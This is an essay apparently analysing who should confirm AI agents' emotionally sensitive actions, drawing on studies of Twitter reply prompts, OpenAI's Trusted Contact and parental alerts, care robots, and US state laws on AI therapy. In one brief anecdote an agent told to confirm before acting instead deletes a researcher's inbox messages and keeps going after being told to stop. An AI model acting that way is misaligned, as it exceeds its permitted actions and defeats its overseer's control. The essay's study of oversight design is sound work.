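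Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revisions, the researchers judged 37 less offensive than the original, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. Some users had only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. About 8% of all prompted replies therefore became less offensive. Counting cancellations, the prompt stopped or softened about one in six.

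Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies overall, with no measurable change in their total number of replies. This effect is smaller than the effect on prompted replies, partly because most offensive replies did not trigger a prompt. Users each sent about six offensive replies during the experiment but wrote only about two that qualified for a prompt, and Twitter showed nobody more than two prompts a day. Prompted users were also slightly less likely to write another qualifying reply later. The prompt worked best the first time, when users cancelled 11% of replies, and less well with each repetition, an early sign of approval fatigue.

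The researchers also expected prompted users to regret fewer of their tweets and so delete fewer afterwards, but deletions did not change. This counts against using such a prompt in the 2 a.m. case, where the main purpose is to prevent regret, although people can regret a message without deleting it.

In the earlier invented example, asking for confirmation was worthwhile only if it stopped more than half of the harmful messages. Twitter's prompt stopped far fewer than half, though it probably burdened users less than the example assumed. It also had no text about the reply's recipient and no suggested rewrite. A warning with both might do better, but neither Twitter's experiment nor the two on approval screens tested a suggested rewrite. With a friend, people may reconsider more readily because they could lose the friendship, or less readily because the friend has hurt them more deeply than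 a stranger could. A classifier that looks for threats and personal attacks would also miss a cold, polite message ending a friendship. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study.

Later projects have applied the idea in other settings. *Key to Kindness* (2024) put it in a phone keyboard, where it could also cover private messages. Participants replied to three simulated WhatsApp threads and three Twitter threads, which the researchers had chosen because they were likely to provoke angry replies. This is closer to messaging a friend, although no real friendship was at stake. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a chatbot that talks with Reddit users who have already posted toxic comments. The chatbot is instructed to be kind and casual and to avoid being "condescending or judgmental", which is good advice for a confirmation request too. It is also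 instructed not to focus on specific comments, but a confirmation request has to focus on one message because that is what the user is deciding about.

### What a question can imply

A badly worded question can make a wrongful act seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. Half of the participants saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw a similar exchange about inspecting a computer. Before and after the exchange, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the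 first group, a large effect. People usually ask about a detail only if they are willing to go ahead, so the question implied that Pepper was willing.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than Pepper's question, may have caused the rise. Their follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), showed 80 people a video in which someone asks Pepper to steal a cash box. In one version Pepper asked which of two boxes to steal, and in the other it said it could not steal either one because stealing is forbidden. The people who heard the question rated the theft as more permissible and the robot's response as less appropriate. Both groups heard the same request, so it can't explain the difference, which largely removes the doubt about the first experiment. However, the refusal may have strengthened participants' objection to stealing, rather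 than the question weakening it. Both experiments measured opinions about a video, not what people would do.

An agent can make the same mistake with a message. Suppose a user asks it to send a cruel message to "Sam", and the contact list has two people named Sam. If the agent asks which one, it implies that the cruelty is acceptable and that it only needs to know the recipient. Jackson and Williams solve this by having the robot check every possible meaning of a request before asking anything. If no meaning is acceptable, the robot explains why. If only one is, the robot says it is assuming that meaning and goes ahead. If several are, it asks only about those.

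The agent shouldn't refuse to send the 2 a.m. message, because ending a friendship isn't wrong and a refusal would overrule the user. But asking "Send it now or at 8 a.m.?" would imply that only the timing is undecided. The agent should give its warning before or together with any question about details, and should offer not sending as one of the choices. Jackson and Williams suggested questions that draw attention to the problem, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", but had not tested them. To a furious user, "Do you really want to do this?" could sound like a scolding. Describing what Alex may conclude from the message points to the same problem with less reproach.

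### When nobody answers

A request for confirmation may go unanswered for a minute or a week. In the meantime, the agent can do nothing, do only the harmless part of the task, or act once a time limit has passed. The best choice depends on who suffers from the delay. For example, a man might ask an agent to tell his sister that their mother is in hospital. The agent holds the message because it will upset her, but the man has switched off his phone on the ward and doesn't see the request to confirm it, so his sister doesn't get the news.

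| If nobody answers | The 2 a.m. message | The news about the mother | The reply to the therapy client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Alex receives nothing until the user decides | The sister may arrive too late | The client hears nothing |
| Do only the harmless part | The agent saves a draft | The agent asks the sister to ring the hospital | The client gets a short acknowledgement |
| Act after a time limit | Alex receives it while the user sleeps | The sister gets the news late | The client gets a reply that no clinician has read |

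Doing nothing is appropriate for the 2 a.m. message, because if the user falls asleep before confirming, the worst likely result is that Alex hears in the morning instead of at night. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends that an agent pause when its user doesn't respond. The software that controls sending has to enforce the pause, because instructing the model to wait doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

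A held request can also go out of date. The user might find it at 8 a.m. and tap "Send as written" without knowing that Alex apologised at 7. Hossain and colleagues recommend a second check if the details of an action change after the review. If the action is sending a message to a friend, a new message from that friend should also prompt the agent to check again.

Stopping whenever there is doubt leaves some legitimate tasks unfinished. Hossain and colleagues tested software that blocked agents' actions when it detected a violation or had too little evidence to check for one. With a complete record of their actions, the agents finished at least 83% of legitimate tasks. When part of the record was missing, the figure fell to 76.7%. Software that checks for emotional harm would lack evidence much more often, because it rarely has a record of a friendship's history.

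The AI can reduce this problem by doing only the harmless part of the task while it waits. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them. It asks right away only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. For the 2 a.m. message, the harmless part is saving the draft. Sending the gentler version isn't harmless, because the user hasn't approved those words and Alex would take them as the user's own. Jackson and Williams do let a robot act on its own guess in one case, a simulated demonstration in their second paper. A person asks for "the vase" when one of two is too fragile to move, and the robot fetches the plastic one and explains why. They add that waiting for confirmation may be better where a wrong guess would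 do serious harm, as it could to a friendship.

A time limit is easiest to defend when delay would probably do more harm than acting and the user has agreed to the limit beforehand. The man on the ward would probably want his sister to get the news even if he never answered a question about its wording. The same rule would be dangerous for the 2 a.m. message because the agent would treat sleep as consent. A single time limit for all messages would therefore be a poor design, and each request should show the limit that applies.

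The therapy client is both the person waiting and the person at risk. Suppose she writes on Friday evening that her sister would be better off without her. The chatbot drafts a reply, and the software holds it for a clinician who returns on Monday. She doesn't know that a draft exists, so she may conclude from the silence that nobody wants to hear what she said. The delay is meant to protect her from a badly worded reply, but the silence could hurt her more. OpenAI's target for human review of serious safety alerts is one hour, and even that is a long time for someone considering suicide.

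While the software holds the chatbot's advice, it can immediately send her a short message that clinicians have approved in advance. The message should confirm that hers arrived, give the number of a crisis line and say truthfully when a person will read what she wrote. If nobody is working at the weekend, "Someone will be with you soon" would be worse than "A clinician will read this on Monday morning", because she might wait instead of ringing the crisis line.

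## Users, parents and trusted contacts as the person asked

The therapy client's service employs clinicians who can check a reply, even if she has to wait until Monday. Most AI agents have no clinician available, so the person asked to confirm will be the user, a parent, a family caregiver or a contact the user chose in advance. That person needs both the right to decide and enough knowledge to decide well, but often has only one of them.

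### The user

Adults have the strongest claim to decide about their own messages, but someone as upset as the 2 a.m. user is poorly placed to check one.

Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. If an AI asked such a person "May I tell your sister?", that belief might lead them to refuse, and nobody else may find out about the crisis. It would be a mistake to treat the refusal as an ordinary wish for privacy, but software that ignored it would overrule an adult based on a detector that may well be wrong.

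The software also has to determine whether the user is an adult. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it automatically moves users to a teen mode if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. But Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that accounts registered to adults never switched to this mode during many days of testing, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. An agent with this fault would accept a 13-year-old's approval as an adult's.

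### A contact chosen in advance

Users can avoid some of this by choosing, while calm, who should hear about a later crisis. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, told NPR that members of her peer support groups had asked for such an option in focus groups. OpenAI had raised the idea in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). At that time the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so a chosen contact offered a way to bring in another person without the authorities.

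OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the process:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, giving an email address and preferably a phone number.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has one week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the feature stays off and the user can name someone else.
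3. Automated systems look for conversations that suggest a serious risk of suicide.
4. When the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
5. Trained reviewers at OpenAI assess the conversation. The company tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no chat details or transcript.

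The software proposes an alert, and an OpenAI reviewer must confirm it before it goes out. The contact only receives the alert, and the user doesn't confirm it either. ChatGPT tells the user that it may send an alert, but the published steps include no button to cancel it. Users can remove their contact in settings at any time.

It makes sense to have a person review the alert because sending it is itself a task that affects emotional wellbeing. A mistaken alert could frighten a friend or reveal a private struggle to someone the user was not ready to tell.

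If the user doesn't receive the notice, OpenAI doesn't send the conversation for human review and the contact isn't alerted. This protects users from secret reports, but a fault in the notice would also block the alert. Another difference is that the May announcement covered talk of self-harm, while the help page mentions only suicide, so someone who describes cutting themselves without any wish to die may no longer be covered.

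A trusted contact usually knows about the user's life but not the conversation. That is enough to do what OpenAI asks, which is to call the user and ask how they are. In its sample message, OpenAI tells contacts that its systems may have misread the conversation and that contacts are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

It would not be enough for approving an agent's actions. To approve the 2 a.m. message, a contact would need to read it and probably some of the quarrel behind it. The contact might also be Alex. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to pick someone they know well, such as a relative or close friend, and each account can have only one contact.

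A trusted contact can also become unsuitable later. If a user names a partner who turns out to be controlling, the user can remove them, but OpenAI sends the partner a brief notice of the removal. The notice is considerate to a friend who would otherwise think they were still the contact, but it could endanger someone trying to leave a relationship quietly. The replacement has to accept a new invitation, so the user has no active contact until then.

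### Finding the feature, and what clinicians think of it

People can choose a contact while calm only if they know the option exists. In September 2026, NPR reported that ChatGPT had never told its reporter, her editor or several other users about Trusted Contact. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account, and the sign-up process did not mention the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter corrected it.

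This was an informal test by a handful of people, and the new user was using ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in that mode, which may explain the chatbot's denial but not why the feature wasn't mentioned during sign-up. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts. By then a user is already in distress and has to find a contact, explain the request and wait for them to accept. Whiteside found the set-up simple but said it might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

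OpenAI says the feature has had "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures, so it is unclear whether most people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT have a trusted contact or hardly any do.

Clinicians have other reservations. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who heads mental health services at the Indian hospital group Fortis Healthcare, told NDTV that therapists judge when and how to involve another person, ideally always with the patient's consent. Users of Trusted Contact consent at set-up, perhaps months before an alert, and are not asked again in a crisis. That is the point of the feature, since a person in crisis might refuse, but nobody then checks whether the contact is still a good choice. Nimesh Desai, another psychiatrist, doubted that an algorithm could capture the finer differences between disturbed thoughts. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to compensate for this, though they must judge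 a stranger from text. NDTV adds that the reviewers may miss cultural nuances, and that users who know about the alerts may become less honest with the chatbot.

Lockman nonetheless thought anything that connects people in danger with others was good in theory, but she wanted to see research on the feature's effects before believing it saves lives.

### Parents and guardians

Parents have authority over young children because they are legally responsible for them. Several laws use this authority to control access to online services. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets the age at 16 where a service relies on consent to process data, and lets member states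 set it as low as 13. Utah's broader App Store Accountability Act, passed in 2025, requires app stores to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, including a chatbot app.

All three laws concern access or data, so a parent typically consents once and is not asked about particular messages. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so the US rule on younger children does not require parental consent for its teenage users.

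Asking a parent also assumes that the parent knows about the chatbot. Torney (2025) told US senators that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew. The figures come from Common Sense Media, where he works.

Parents know a child's history, sleep and moods better than any company reviewer, but often know less about the child's friendships. Suppose the person writing to Alex at 2 a.m. is 15. Her father might know that the two quarrel every month and make up within days, and tell her to wait. Or he might dislike Alex and gladly approve the message. Either way, she has to tell him about a fight she may have wanted to keep private, which is a serious intrusion just to check a message that threatens nobody's safety.

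### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

ChatGPT doesn't ask parents to approve messages, but it may alert them to a danger, as with Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the original alerts, and OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the current rules.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Adults | Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's |
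| Who has to agree | The user and the contact | The teenager and the parent |
| What can prompt an alert | Signs of serious suicide risk | Signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating, or a ban over conversations about violence |
| What the recipient can read | The general reason, but no chats | The general reason, but no chats |
| How it ends | Either person can withdraw, and the contact is told if the user removes them | Either person can unlink, and the parent is told if the teenager does |

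Trained staff review the self-harm alerts before they go out, so a company reviewer again does the confirming. Unlike the steps for Trusted Contact, the published steps for parental alerts don't include notifying the teenager first, so the teenager may not get a chance to speak to the parent before the alert arrives.

Common Sense Media has tested the delays several times. When the alerts launched in September 2025, Bitdefender, a security company, reported that OpenAI would try to reach parents within a few hours. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. In July and August 2026, its testers entered 990 prompts on an account registered to a 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. The linked parent account received two alerts, three hours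 and three days after the first crisis-level message.

OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, with the new alerts about eating disorders. Testers entered 450 prompts on a second account, which also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. These alerts were clearly faster, but two are too few to show that parents will usually be notified so quickly. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened an hour or a day earlier.

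Alerts worked less well on new accounts. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen accounts with no chat history, each linked to a parent account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in sessions that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All the conversations included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and none produced an alert. OpenAI responded that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer.

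Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history of troubling conversations than on how severe a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would have little protection on the first night of a crisis. The results also fit other explanations. Testers could see only whether an alert arrived, so the detector may have flagged some conversations for which a reviewer then decided not to send an alert. A more sensitive detector could help if the current one missed those conversations, but not if reviewers rejected them.

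Smaller services can evidently send alerts faster. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky list what outsiders don't know, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. They add that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because people don't understand or don't adopt them.

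### When the parent is the danger

One of the four invented teenagers, Amara, is 14 and lives with an abusive father. In the test messages, she warned that if ChatGPT contacted "my dad", he would kill her. Common Sense Media counts the missing alerts as failures, and they probably were for the other three teenagers. But an alert to Amara's father might have been worse than no alert.

When OpenAI launched the alerts, it accepted that some would be false alarms and argued that alerting a parent, who could step in, was better than staying silent. This is a good argument if the parent will help, because a false alarm then leads to an anxious evening and an awkward conversation. If the parent is violent, even a correct alert can cause harm, so a more accurate detector would not help Amara.

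A reviewer who read Amara's messages would see the problem but could not alert any adult except her father through the product. OpenAI lets a teenager link with only one parent or guardian at a time, and Trusted Contact is available only to users 18 and over. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact with parental oversight. That might not help Amara if her father had to approve the contact. Unlinking the accounts would stop the alerts, but OpenAI would tell her father that she had unlinked them.

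In August 2021, Apple announced Communication Safety, a feature that detects sexually explicit images in a child's messages, blurs them and warns the child. Apple originally planned to notify a parent if a child aged 12 or under viewed or sent the image anyway. More than 90 civil society groups argued in an open letter that Apple was assuming a healthy relationship between parent and child, when the adult in charge of the account might be abusive. They said LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk. Apple dropped the parental notices before it released the feature that December, but kept the warning to the child and gave them the option to message an adult they trusted.

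Apple's revised design leaves the choice to the child, who usually knows which adults are safe. But a child may tell nobody, out of shame or because an adult has persuaded them to keep a secret. A suicidal teenager may be even less likely to ask for help, so Apple's design can't simply replace ChatGPT's alerts. A better arrangement for a case like Amara's would let a teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, without the parent learning who it was.

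### Caregivers and care robots

Family caregivers often know an adult's daily life in detail, but caring for someone doesn't by itself give them the right to decide for that person. That right normally comes from the adult's own agreement or from a legal arrangement, which may cover money and medical treatment but not friendships. Suppose a man with mild dementia wants to send his son an angry message, and his AI agent asks his daughter to approve it. She may know that he will soon forget the quarrel. But she may also be fighting with her brother over who pays for their father's care, which would give her reasons of her own to approve or block the message.

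*Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) cites a trial of a home robot for older people with cognitive impairments. The older people found the robot useful and enjoyable, while their relatives wanted to set it up and control it.

Stegner and Mutlu observed and interviewed paid caregivers, seven in all, at a senior living facility in the American Midwest, and then sketched how a robot might fit into the work. In one sketch, a robot arrives to help a resident and finds that she is upset. It can't give her the support she needs, so it stops and alerts a caregiver, who comes to comfort her while the robot gets on with other tasks.

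This is a handover, since the caregiver takes over the situation instead of approving the robot's planned action. It suits emotional distress better than a request for permission would. If a robot finds a woman crying and asks its supervisor whether to deliver her snack anyway, neither answer gives her the company she needs. The caregivers saw comfort as central to their own job, and one couldn't imagine a robot providing it because it "doesn't have a beating heart". But another thought the robot should try to calm a distressed resident before helping her.

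A second example in the study does include a confirmation step. A resident with diabetes asks the robot for a piece of candy. The robot tells the resident that it has to check and then asks the caregiver, so the resident knows that someone is deciding, unlike the therapy client whose draft reply waited over the weekend. The caregiver can also tell the robot how to handle such requests in future.

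The candy example also shows how easily a confirmation step can take a decision away from the person entitled to make it. A diabetic adult who understands the risk has the right to eat candy, and a caregiver's duty to follow a care plan doesn't remove that right. Stegner and Mutlu acknowledge the conflict and want the robot to respect both the care plan and the resident's autonomy, but they don't say whose decision should prevail when a competent resident insists. They didn't interview residents or families, who might have answered differently from the staff. They also didn't build or test the robot, so the study offers informed suggestions about whom to ask but no evidence that asking works.

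The observations show that staff in the assisted living section were constantly interrupted and often left one resident partway through a task to help another. A robot's question about candy would be one more interruption. The caregiver on duty might also know too little about the resident to answer well. Residents' preferences, down to the order of the blankets on the bed, were not in their medical records, so each caregiver had to learn them over time. A new member of staff would have full authority to answer the robot but would know almost nothing about the resident's preferences.

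### Keeping the wrong person out

An employer may own the software a worker uses, but that doesn't entitle it to know how the worker feels. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users on wellbeing. Participants in a group of four academics said they would not use such a robot if their employer could see the data. They feared having to "perform a type of wellness" for the company, and thought a healthcare provider might be more trustworthy. Four academics can't represent workers in general, but their worry is reasonable. If an employee asks an AI to send an angry message to a manager, the AI should not ask the company to approve it.

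Software can prevent some of these conflicts by barring anyone who is the recipient or subject of a message from approving it. This would exclude Alex, the manager and, if the message concerned the dispute over care, the daughter. Users could also list people who must never receive a request, and name a second contact in case the first is asleep or has become the cause of the problem. These rules cannot identify an abusive father from his account details, so a child also needs a private way to report that a parent is unsafe.

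Some people have nobody to name as a trusted contact. Lockman told NPR that people who have never spoken to anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to respond when a chatbot suggests naming one. She added that a chatbot can't help someone choose a contact the way a trained mental health provider can.

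## Licensed professionals as the person asked

A therapist is an obvious person to check what a chatbot tells her client, because she has training that most parents and trusted contacts lack and could lose her licence for a careless decision. But several US states limit what a therapist may let AI do. In Illinois, her approval makes some uses lawful but does not affect the legality of others.

### What approval can authorise in Illinois

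Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on 1 August 2025, according to a news release from the state's licensing regulator (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*) bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also limits what that professional may hand over to AI. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

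| What the AI does for a licensed professional | Whether her approval makes it lawful |
|---|---|
| Manages appointments and bills, or drafts messages about logistics | Already lawful, though she stays fully responsible |
| Prepares client records and therapy notes | Already lawful, but if the AI works with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing |
| Drafts a treatment plan or a therapeutic recommendation | Yes, once she has reviewed it |
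| Makes a therapeutic decision independently | No, she has to make the decision |
| Holds a therapeutic conversation with a client | No |
| Detects emotions or mental states | No |

A licensed professional's approval is enough only for treatment plans and recommendations. For example, software could propose that a therapy client call her sister once a week, and the therapist could change the call to a letter before adopting the plan.

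The therapist can't approve a conversation in the same way. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support, reassurance and empathy in response to distress, so the chatbot's message congratulating the client on avoiding her sister would almost certainly count. Even if the therapist taps "approve" before the chatbot sends the message, the chatbot is still talking to the client.

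The law is less clear if the therapist sends an AI-drafted reply under her own name. The AI has no direct contact with the client, and the draft resembles a recommendation that she has reviewed. However, the Act limits AI to administrative work and to support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and the only messages it expressly allows AI to draft are about logistics. Either reading is defensible, but the fines give her a reason to choose the stricter one. The short acknowledgement to a client who writes on a Friday evening carries less legal risk, because clinicians can write it in advance and ordinary code can send it.

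As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) listed physicians among the licensed professionals, but the enacted definition excludes them. The Act's limits on what a licensed professional may let AI do therefore don't appear to bind psychiatrists who practise as physicians. Read literally, the Act would also stop these psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators can hardly have intended.

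### The ban on detecting emotions

The bill as introduced did not mention detecting emotions or mental states. Legislators later added a ban on detecting them, which could remove the signal needed to trigger a request for confirmation.

Software usually has to infer something about the client before it can hold a dangerous exchange for a therapist to review. The safety model in Grow Therapy's coaching service checks for suicidal thoughts and psychotic symptoms, which are mental states in the ordinary sense. The Act doesn't define "detect" or "mental states". A court might limit the ban to software marketed as reading feelings from a face or voice, but the wording doesn't require that.

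The ban would still allow some triggers. Software could hold every message, which takes no inference, or hold only messages on topics that the client and therapist had listed together. It could also respond when a client presses a button marked "I don't feel safe". But these triggers miss indirect statements. A client who writes that her sister would be better off without her has pressed no button and used no alarming word, and the ban appears to forbid software from detecting what she means.

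The ban applies to licensed professionals, so it doesn't clearly cover a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. OpenAI can scan an Illinois adult's conversations for suicide risk and alert a trusted contact, but a therapist who lets software do the same for clients may be breaking the law. As a result, people with a therapist could be monitored less than people without one.

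The Act has no exemption for research, so it would be hard to gather evidence in Illinois about whether such detection helps. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited exemption for clinical studies.

### Other states and the European Union

Colorado's 2026 law resembles Illinois's, but according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*, it allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication as long as the provider, the client and the AI are interacting in real time. The rule took effect on 12 August. A therapist who approves an AI's draft days later would not satisfy it. Being present lets the therapist step in at once, but it removes the main attraction of a chatbot, its availability between appointments. The law exempts research that an ethics board oversees, as well as wellness tools such as mood monitors if they clearly disclose that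 they don't replace clinical care.

Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app company, explains that companies in Nevada may not present AI as a therapist, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Nevada also bars clinicians from using AI in direct care. Utah permits mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising. None of the duties Moen lists for Utah requires a clinician to approve anything.

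New York is among the states that regulate companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. Moen reports that operators must tell users they are talking to an AI and have a protocol for referring those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Software can follow such a protocol only if it detects those thoughts, so New York in effect requires companies to use AI in a way close to what Illinois forbids therapists to allow. Scult and colleagues describe New York as poised to adopt stricter rules on AI in mental healthcare.

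Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. They don't have to approve each output, so a service whose staff read only flagged cases might comply. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) classes health interventions built on language models as high-risk, though a wellness app that is not a medical device may fall outside that category. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, so Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone.

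| Place | Whether AI may talk with someone about their distress | What a clinician's approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Not with a licensed professional's clients | Makes treatment plans and recommendations lawful |
| Colorado | Only with the provider taking part live | Makes treatment plans and recommendations lawful |
| Nevada | Not as professional mental health care | Nothing that Moen lists |
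| Utah | Yes, with disclosure and limits on the use of data | Nothing, since the law doesn't ask for it |
| New York | Yes, with disclosure and a crisis protocol | Nothing, since the law doesn't ask for it |
| EU | Yes, but high-risk systems will need human oversight | Nothing for single replies |

California came closest to requiring a confirmation step. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes Senate Bill 903, which would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice. Moen reports a veto of California's AI-therapy bill, which appears to be Senate Bill 903.

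Counts of state bans don't show these differences. For example, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, whose law Moen describes as one sentence on advertising.

### How often anyone is watching

Few published studies have had people supervise a mental health chatbot while it was in use. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. They conclude that "only a few" maintained human oversight and name seven chatbots with some form of it.

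Those seven differ widely. Clinicians or trained counsellors supervised Limbic Care, Therabot and VCounselor, and moderators checked conversations on Clare and Emohaa. Therapists controlled ExpandXR, which uses augmented reality for exposure exercises, and could end a scenario at any point. With ComPeer, the research team only stayed in contact with participants. Even counting ComPeer, the seven make up a third of the chatbots. The review calls Therabot's arrangement the most rigorous, though staff corrected its bad replies only afterwards.

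Five of the studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so their supervisors were less likely to see the cases that most need a clinician. The review covers peer-reviewed research and under-represents commercial products, which may have more oversight or less.

Contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* disagree about whether a clinician must always be involved. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman thinks one must, because AI has not shown that it can evaluate its own work without bias. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, would tie the amount of oversight to the evidence of safety, and thinks no generative AI is ready to treat people unsupervised. The law professor Hank Greely puts the burden of proof on AI's promoters, but would drop the requirement if they could show that care was at least as good without it. The psychologist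 Robert Levenson adds that human overseers tire and lose concentration, so the fair comparison is how often terrible outcomes occur with AI and with human therapists. Greely and Levenson are right that this is an empirical question, but the 21 studies in the review can't answer it, because only two of them formally monitored harmful events.

### Approval before the client sees the reply

Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a medical chatbot that interviews patients but may not give individual medical advice. The chatbot writes a summary, and a physician reviews and approves any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it. The paper behind the design, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), presents this as a way to keep licensed professionals accountable for medical decisions.

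The design depends on separating the interview from the advice. Asking a patient where his stomach hurts doesn't treat him, but being listened to is part of the treatment in therapy. The Illinois definition of therapeutic communication includes reflecting a client's thoughts and emotions. A therapy chatbot that needed approval for anything therapeutic could therefore do little by itself except arrange appointments.

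Written therapy suits prior approval better, because clients don't expect an instant answer. In internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, patients work through online exercises and therapists answer their messages. Lamm and colleagues had 54 clinicians rate AI and therapist replies to five invented messages without telling them which were which. The AI's replies averaged 4.00 for overall quality on a five-point scale, and the therapists' averaged 3.96. The AI also scored somewhat higher for empathy.

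The therapists took a median of 18 minutes per reply. If checking a draft took five minutes, a therapist could answer more than three messages in the time she now spends on one. That saving is a guess, since nobody in the experiment edited or approved a draft.

Some raters found the AI's replies generic or excessively empathetic, and Lamm and colleagues add that the replies sometimes challenged patients too little. The draft congratulating the client about her sister also challenges her too little. Because it is warm and well written, a reviewer has to notice that a question is missing.

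### Rating soon after sending

Doctors must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot owned by the French health and insurance company Alan, within 15 minutes. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in a chat service that general practitioners (GPs) already staffed. The GP can hide a message, which means taking over the conversation, or stop Mo at any time. Mo never resumes after being stopped. When Mo finishes, the GP reviews the whole exchange and contacts the patient.

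Mo sent 1,265 messages during a three-week experiment. GPs rated 45 of them (3.6%) as poor and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report no harm from those three. The GPs who rated the messages also supervised Mo. Alan funded the study, and five of the six authors worked there.

This timing is a problem when a message could cause emotional harm. Answers typically reached patients in about 12 seconds, and patients typically replied in just over a minute. Mo sent only about four messages per completed conversation, so it could finish in five or six minutes, before the first rating was due. GPs may have rated messages much sooner than the rule required, but the rule doesn't ensure that a doctor sees a message before the patient acts on it.

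Hiding a hurtful message can't undo the hurt. Mo's patients can also see that a doctor has hidden something, which could worry someone who is already anxious.

Alan kept Mo out of conversations that showed signs of mental distress requiring a person, where the arrangement would matter most. Mo treated 640 of 1,566 conversations as out of scope, either for this reason or because they involved administrative matters. The low number of hidden messages therefore doesn't show how the arrangement would work for distressed people.

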